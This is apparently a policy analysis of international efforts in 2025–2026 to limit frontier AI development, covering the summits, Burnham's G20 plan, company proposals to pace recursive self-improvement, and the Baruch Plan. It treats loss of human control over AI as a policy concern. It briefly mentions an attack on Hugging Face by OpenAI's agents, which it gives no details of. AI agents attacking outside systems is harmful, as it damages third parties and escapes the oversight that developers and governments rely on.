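Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made more specific promises there. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. No other promise from the summits comes as close to a limit on frontier development. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and no government can penalise a breach. In *Burnham should regulate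 AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that Britain should keep regulating AI where people use it, but also require the most powerful models to be tested before release.

The governments' own work on thresholds mostly lapsed at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. France had widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and access to the technology. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against paralysing AI with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The British government objected instead that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

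India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries endorsed its declaration, and this time the United States, Britain and China all did so. The declaration described voluntary projects for spreading the benefits of AI and set no limits on its development. Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's technology adviser, told delegates that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

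The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the part of the agenda dealing with extreme risks had shrunk. The US signature in New Delhi is therefore weak evidence that the country would accept a limit.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly also created, without a vote, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts report each year on the evidence, but they may not prescribe policy or examine military AI. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested groups, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, and participants take on no obligations. Even so, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against.

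### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which it opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it.

Those states must make sure AI use respects human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions. They must provide for transparency and oversight, protect privacy and equality, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. They must also assess and reduce the risks of AI systems throughout their life, and consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, though each state decides that for itself. National oversight bodies monitor compliance, and states report periodically to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors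 and cannot impose penalties.

The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel negotiated the convention with European governments from 2022 to 2024. The hardest question was whether its obligations should cover private companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered, while the American delegation wanted the obligations to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to include companies. The negotiators agreed that each state must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's terms to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen.

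Governments disagreed less about security matters, which several of them wanted left out. The convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although the state must still respect international law. Campaign groups objected to both exemptions, but the negotiators had reduced these groups' influence early in 2023 by moving the drafting into a closed group of states, at American request.

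In two-level game terms, the Europeans gave up much of the convention's force to bring it within the American win-set. The Biden administration, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. But signing only signals an intention to ratify, and Trump has given no indication that he will. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and it had none by its first anniversary in September 2025.

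The convention would not limit frontier AI even if more states ratified it. It exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights or democracy, and it sets no ceiling on training compute or a model's capabilities. A company could therefore train a model of any size without breaching it. China took no part in the negotiations.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

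Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On the eve of his first speech to the UN General Assembly, he told reporters that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said he would reassure Trump that Britain's approach was measured.

In his speech on 22 September, Burnham promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He said elected governments should take the fundamental decisions about the technology, and proposed global principles and standards to secure transparency and access for governments. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that his model was the small working groups the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, whose principles each country then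 implemented at home.

That model shows how a political commitment can lead to binding rules. After 2008, governments agreed on how much capital banks should hold, and national regulators wrote the figures into domestic law without needing a treaty. But the crisis had already hurt the banks of most G20 members, and an American president, George W. Bush, called the first leaders' summit. Burnham is asking governments to act on AI before the worst harm occurs, and the United States is the main sceptic.

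His tone had changed by 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. A cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline the week before, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. He also cited a letter from the AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though its officials "remain highly uncertain" about this. They were firmer about existing safety techniques, saying they saw "no reliable evidence" that these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

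What worried Burnham most was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He called for "a line in the sand" and set out four principles, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes as guardrails:

- People must keep control of AI systems, notice when something is going wrong and be able to step in.
- Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
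- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public, for example in science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would mainly require companies to disclose more. Only the first could limit what they build, and whether it does depends on how governments define control. If governments ruled that an AI system may not design its successor without human direction, companies would have to give up a perhaps very profitable method of development. If they required only a researcher's signature at the end of the process, almost nothing would change. Bessent left the same question open when he described the understanding in Shenzhen as being that humans should be "involved" in military decisions.

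Burnham has not said whether the compact would be legally binding, and his 2008 model suggests it would not be. He also has not explained what would happen to a country that broke it.

The AISI is to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. These could matter more than the principles, since a testing standard might specify which dangerous abilities to look for, how much access testers need and what counts as a failure. Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's expertise. This is useful even to the United States, because the AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). For smaller states, the offer could work as a side payment, giving them evaluations they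 could not afford to run themselves.

The leaders' summit will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, as the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) confirms. Burnham admitted to the MPs that the world could not wait that long to act.

### Resistance from Washington

Three weeks before Burnham's UN speech, the G20 moved in the opposite direction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios hosted its technology ministers in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September. A White House official said beforehand that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Stan reports that Canada had signalled it would argue for balancing innovation and safety.

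All the members, including Britain, Canada, China and Russia, then endorsed the American text, known as the Carolina Principles. Eastland explains in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that the text is not binding. The principles favour separate rules for each sector over new AI regulators, and include a request that governments weigh the cost of delaying new products. The heads of Nvidia and OpenAI attended, and Elon Musk joined by video. Nvidia's Jensen Huang urged governments to regulate actual harm and "not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm". That advice would rule out most of Burnham's agenda, because loss of control over AI is still a hypothetical harm.

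The leaders are due to adopt the principles formally in Miami, just before Trump hands Burnham the G20 presidency. As Stan points out, the G20 cannot compel anyone, but governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. Britain would then be asking the G20 to support independent checks on developers just after it had advised against new regulators.

The two texts are partly compatible. The Carolina Principles call on governments and companies to vet new technologies together, and the AISI already exists and has no regulatory powers. The ministers' declaration in North Carolina also had a section on AI standards, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. InfoCom also reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen warned the meeting of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google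 DeepMind also asked for international standards and oversight. Washington would therefore find technical standards the easiest part of Burnham's plan to accept.

Trump himself has been less accommodating. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He has since spoken of moderate safety rules, including after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, but has not applied the idea to the G20.

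China's position is also uncertain. Beijing has endorsed many non-binding texts, and G20 members have had shared AI principles since 2019. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition or rivalry in the passages on AI governance. He takes this as evidence of real cooperation, but governments may equally be avoiding contentious subjects because every member has to approve the wording. Eastland reports that in the week of the North Carolina meeting, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology. Chinese officials could easily say the same of standards from an institute that works closely with American companies.

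### Divisions in London

The fullest account of the British side is an early December Politico article, which the Greek news site enikos.gr retells at length. Most of Politico's sources were anonymous, and some plainly disliked how Burnham had handled the subject. One official had the impression that he did not care about AI at all when he took office. Some officials suspected that he had mainly wanted an announcement for the committee hearing, which his allies denied. One person familiar with the preparations said that Burnham and his team were still working on the four principles the weekend before the hearing.

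Others thought the plan was unclear. A Labour MP called it a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said publicly that the principles needed much more work. Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary until the government abolished her department in the summer, defended Burnham's evidence, calling it a very important moment. She also said ministers had discussed making AI central to the G20 presidency before Burnham became prime minister, so the idea is older than the rushed wording suggests.

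This looks like a government that adopted a goal before deciding what it was willing to demand, rather than an agency trying to block an agreement. Some officials favour two stages. The first would be technical standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could largely monitor themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which they expect the United States, China or both to resist. Even the first stage may take longer than Burnham has implied. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at the AISI until August, thought fully developed standards would take years.

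The G20's calendar adds to the difficulty. British officials plan to raise the principles privately in Miami. They expect no separate session on technology there, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for Britain at the G20, said that officials usually settle the outline of a summit agreement at meetings in December or January and again in March. Britain therefore has about four months to decide what it wants.

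Burnham also has little British law to offer as an example. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed competing priorities. It called for a law against pursuing superintelligence and for Britain to lead negotiations on an international ban. The bill Burnham promoted in November deals with the cyber security of essential services and data centres. Until Britain regulates frontier developers, other governments can ask why they should do so first.

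### Could middle powers act first?

Someone familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the approach might have to resemble a coalition of the willing, the term used for the countries backing Ukraine. Another source said success would be an enormous victory for middle powers, meaning countries such as Britain, Canada, France and Japan that have money and expertise but do not lead in frontier AI.

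Their best reason for acting first is that the G20 works by consensus, so Washington or Beijing can block any text. A smaller group could agree on testing standards and incident reports without waiting for either. It would also have an agreement ready if a serious accident changed opinion in the two capitals. The G20 itself has already acted once without the United States, which stayed away when leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration covering AI in 2025. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argued that others would step forward if Washington stepped back.

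But that declaration was mostly about development and fair access, and it contained no requests or requirements for the companies that build frontier models. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, and a coalition that included neither country could not stop them from training a model at home.

Britain's dependence on American AI became clear in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two of its most capable models. Keir Starmer's government, then in its last weeks, asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The cut-off was temporary, but in August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would get early access to new models under a later White House framework, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

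Companies can withhold access too. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the AISI its latest model. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true, since the companies share their models voluntarily and may refuse at any time.

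Middle powers have some leverage because they could make independent testing a condition of selling a model in their markets, and developers would lose sales by ignoring a large enough group. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so Parliament has authority over part of a leading developer's work, although Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, could move that work elsewhere. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough suggests that Britain could gain more influence by expanding its data centres and backing open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models would make Britain less dependent on American companies but would be harder to control, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have copied.

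Market rules would apply to a model only when its developer tried to sell it abroad. The danger Burnham described to MPs could arise earlier, while a company was using its newest system to build the next one and before it had offered either for sale. To regulate that work, a coalition would need to bring in the United States and China, perhaps through trade measures like those that drew reluctant states into the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Those measures worked against countries that needed the members' markets and supplies. On frontier AI, the coalition's members would be threatening to shut out models that their own businesses and governments increasingly rely on.

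## The AI companies: calls to slow down, a voluntary accord and lobbying

In 2026 several AI companies asked governments to prepare for a limit on frontier AI that would restrict the companies themselves. More than a thousand employees wanted tools for slowing AI research, Anthropic's chief executive wanted a legal speed limit, and OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules. So far the US government has obtained a one-page promise from six companies to police themselves. Other companies and investors have spent far more on elections than Anthropic has, mostly to keep regulation light.

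### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to back international work on technical tools and governance that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next ones.

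The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies. The signature of Meta's chief scientist did not commit Meta.

The employees' request was modest, and a company gave up little by endorsing the letter, because governments could build all the tools the employees wanted and never use them. But two governments cannot agree to limit the pace of AI research unless they can measure it. The Washington think tank IFP followed up by recommending that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them.

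### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic had raised the idea of an international limit in June, when it warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. It suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development and cited arms control agreements as models, but gave few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

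Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in September. He said two things had convinced him that AI companies must slow down: AI's growing part in building new AI, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
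- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and would publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not suppress a finding for being unfavourable. The second step would need an antitrust waiver from the US government, because competition law might treat an agreement among rivals to slow their products as collusion.

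For the third step, Amodei described four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared it to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and thought it was just about possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions.

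Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as the answer to that problem and calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They could work between American companies and their own government, but between rival states they would run into the transparency–security trade-off, because someone with an employee's access could learn how to copy a model while checking whether its developer was keeping a promise. This difficulty has already appeared inside the United States, where, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

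In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible American law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

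The speed limit is the most specific part. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to the proposal.

Such a wait would matter more as automation speeds up. Suppose each model has to do the work of building the next. If that work takes 300 days, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by less than a third. If it takes 30 days, the wait cuts the number of generations from about twelve a year to three. There could never be more than about four generations a year, however fast the research became. In practice the effect would be weaker, because older models could keep working during the wait.

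Beijing is unlikely to welcome the whole package, because China would have to accept a limit on its developers while the United States went on restricting their access to chips, which would tend to keep them in second place. Amodei would presumably reply that without the restrictions, American companies could not risk slowing down at all.

### What the other developers said

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. In November, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same figures and proposed using them to measure the industry's pace, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. This would give negotiators a number to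 discuss, but companies would have to test on the same text, and the number would not reflect gains from later stages of training.

Elon Musk, who heads xAI, also endorsed Amodei's September essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, however, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not affect a model that its developer used only to build the next one. Musk had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and founded xAI the same year.

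The head of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Google nevertheless released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Meta's leaders have said less about the pace of AI development. Mark Zuckerberg called the White House accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Meta has long argued for open models, which it says let more people build on and inspect the technology. Days before the employees published their letter, leading AI companies signed a separate letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic instead published its own position, which denied that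 it had ever advocated a ban and called for action against large-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. During a slowdown, others could keep improving any open model already released.

### Nvidia and the investors

Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train frontier models, so a limit on training would reduce demand for its main product. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the G20's technology ministers not to regulate hypothetical harm. But he has campaigned longest against export controls on chips.

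In May 2025 Huang called those controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had encouraged Chinese companies such as Huawei to develop their own chips. He argued that the United States would gain more if the world's developers, including China's, built on American technology. Nvidia had just taken a charge of $4.5 billion on chips it could no longer sell to China, and Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. He also opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, and Donald Trump agreed that month to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres, however, tightened the controls.

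Huang's argument has some merit, because a Chinese industry with its own chips would be harder for Washington to restrict, and foreign governments would know less about its size. But selling China better chips now would help its developers catch up. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls, and Nvidia would bear much of their cost.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI start-ups, opposes strict rules mainly on the grounds that they burden small companies more than large ones and that a country that slows down may lose to China. David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stirring up fear to capture regulators. Neither position is easy to reconcile with an international limit, although a limit that also bound China would partly address the firm's worry about losing.

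### The White House accord

Trump invited the industry's leaders to the White House on 29 September, after the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's first essay. Six of them signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with him: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

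Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions, during training and use. It must watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and ensure that its models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

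The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it has no penalty for breaches, no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, which reports to that company's board. If a company publicly promised audits but didn't carry them out, consumer protection authorities might accuse it of deception, but they could not make it hold a model back.

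The four layers resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, but they lack its employee-like access and its right to publish. They do not limit the pace of development, and another government would learn from the audits only if a company chose to share them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on standards and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Anthropic can use that acknowledgement to argue for legislation, though opponents can argue that the accord makes it unnecessary.

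The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), sees the accord as a retreat. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system under which the government itself would examine frontier models before their release. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The report could reopen the question of binding rules, but the force's main task is to keep the United States ahead.

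### Lobbying and election money

The largest known political fund in the industry opposes most of what Amodei wants. Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other backers launched a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours a single, light national framework over state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI safety law.

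Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not prove what OpenAI wants. Still, OpenAI's president was funding a campaign against the author of a state safety law a year before the company asked for mandatory national safety laws. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants one federal rule in place of many state rules, but they would conflict if the fund also opposed a strict federal rule.

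By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to super PACs for state elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry, which fits its public preference for light regulation. The same month, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, which is also consistent with Anthropic's public position. The gift is less than a third of Meta's sum and at most a fifth of what Leading the Future started with.

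Ordinary lobbying costs much less. In disclosures to Congress for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI. These figures all predate the main midterm campaign. Lobbying disclosures list the bills a company discussed but not the changes it asked for.

### Does a company need its rivals to slow down too?

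Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk one alone. Suppose, for example, that two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 8 points, and if both race, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. Each company gets more points by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer to slow down together. A penalty of 4 points for racing would change this, because racing alone would then give a company 6 points, less than the 8 it would get if both slowed down.

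But suppose each company fears an accident so much that racing alone is worth only 7 to it. Each will then slow down if it is sure the other will, since slowing down together is worth 8, and will race only if it expects the other to race. In that case the companies need proof of each other's behaviour more than a penalty. Amodei's emphasis on evaluators suggests that he thinks the leading American companies are close to this position. Musk's doubt that research will slow suggests the opposite.

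Anthropic has already slowed down a little on its own. Amodei said in November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. This partly answers Infobae's complaint in September that Anthropic had offered only to be watched. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that time Anthropic would have needed anyway.

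If Amodei's figures are right, American companies could slow down for a while even if China did not. He puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. At worst, a 90-day wait for each of two successive models would use up six months of that lead. The US could therefore pass a law before there is an international agreement, but the law would soon make an agreement more urgent. Until there was one, each extra month of delay would strengthen the argument of legislators who say that America is handing its lead to China.

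### Or do the leaders want protection?

Trump asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation they get and shape it for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes the same charge against Amodei, saying that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let established companies keep new ones out.

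Anthropic's own proposals do not fit this charge well. The framework it published in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups, probably including Le Pogam's, would be exempt. A well-funded newcomer could still cross the threshold before selling anything, and would then face audits, risk reports every six months and perhaps a government veto. Complying would cost it proportionately more than it would cost Anthropic.

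Companies seeking protection also tend to ask for relief from other laws. Amodei says a federal law should mostly leave states free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Both positions would leave Anthropic more exposed to state regulation and lawsuits.

A limit on pace could also protect a leader by making it harder for rivals to overtake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raises a similar suspicion about the company's call in June, which came days after it had reportedly filed for the sale. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".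 A company can want both safety and protection from rivals, and a negotiator may not care which matters more to the company as long as it supports the limit. DuPont, for example, came to support limits on ozone-depleting chemicals when it could expect to profit from substitutes.

Anthropic's motive matters more when its interests change. If it lost its lead and still asked for a speed limit, it would be hard to say that it was only protecting its position. Google claims that the model it released on 18 November ranks first on one index of coding agents, so that test may come soon. The wording of the speed limit would also be evidence of Anthropic's motive. Its own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same condition, and "the frontier" meant the best models in the industry, the leader would have to wait while its followers caught up, whereas a company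 trying to protect its position would want everyone to wait.

The best evidence of each company's motives would be the amendments its lobbyists request if Congress takes up a bill. A company that needs rules to restrain its rivals would probably want inspectors to have real access to every large developer, including itself. A company that wants to protect its own business would probably care more about extending the rules to smaller competitors, overriding state law and exempting its internal research from inspection.

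## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the atomic energy industry, and that no country be allowed to run them for itself. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up at the end of the process. The plan is named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations. It was more drastic than AI companies' promises of evaluators and auditors, who would check work that stays in private hands.

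Scientists were the first to propose international control of atomic energy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged it on Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, a year before the first bomb test. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In December 1945 Joseph Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the question, and the United States needed a proposal to take to it. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode as a precedent for technologies such as AI, points out that Byrnes did this partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress.

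### Ownership in place of inspection

Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was the only nuclear physicist, and the other three were business executives. The result is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues set out to design an inspection system and gave up, as they explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each country meant to do with its output. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would question staff of every rank and learn industrial secrets, which would annoy Americans as much as anyone. Able scientists would not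 want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise new kinds of plant.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It alone would mine, refine and enrich uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium, and study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and run small reactors and some power stations under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority.

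International ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to follow the ore through refineries and reactors to see whether any goes missing. If only the Authority may mine, any other mine is a violation, a "red light" whatever its owner intends. The consultants also thought a secret programme would involve too many large and unusual undertakings, from the mine to the bomb, for a country to hide them all. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the rule would raise the chance of detection at any given level of access and so ease the transparency–security trade-off.

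The physics and geology of the time suited this scheme. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, geologists expected to find rich deposits only in special conditions, and industry had little other use for it. The Authority's staff would know the plants from running them, and could choose designs and ore deposits that were easy to audit. The scheme would still involve some intrusion, because the Authority's geologists would have to survey for uranium inside every country. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant, it might have to convince an international court before its staff could enter.

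A country might also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not expect UN guards to prevent this. They wanted plants and stockpiles spread among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar facilities and could respond. The plan therefore offered early warning and a roughly equal start in any new arms race.

The consultants relied on a weak technical assumption, that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in another isotope, which would make it useless for bombs unless someone carried out a difficult separation. They admitted that new methods might get around this. Doubts spread so quickly that within two weeks of the report's publication General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project, called leading scientists together to assess the idea, according to the US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal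 Report* (1946). Even with denaturing, the consultants expected the Authority to produce about half of all atomic power. Without it, the Authority would have had to run far more of the industry or rely on the kind of inspection the consultants had rejected.

### What Baruch changed

Harry Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. The appointment resembled a concession to doubtful senators, but it had a major drawback, since it also gave Baruch the power to rewrite the policy. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. On 14 June he told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

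Baruch's most famous change was to demand guaranteed punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had instead counted on early warning to let other countries act. Some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace argued that it was also pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Council's permission.

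Zaidi and Dafoe agree with Wallace. They add that Baruch had stressed the veto's importance to the American public so often that he could hardly compromise on it. He had narrowed his own win-set over a clause with little practical value to the United States. The veto probably mattered more to Soviet diplomats, who expected to lose most votes at the UN and relied on it as their main legal protection.

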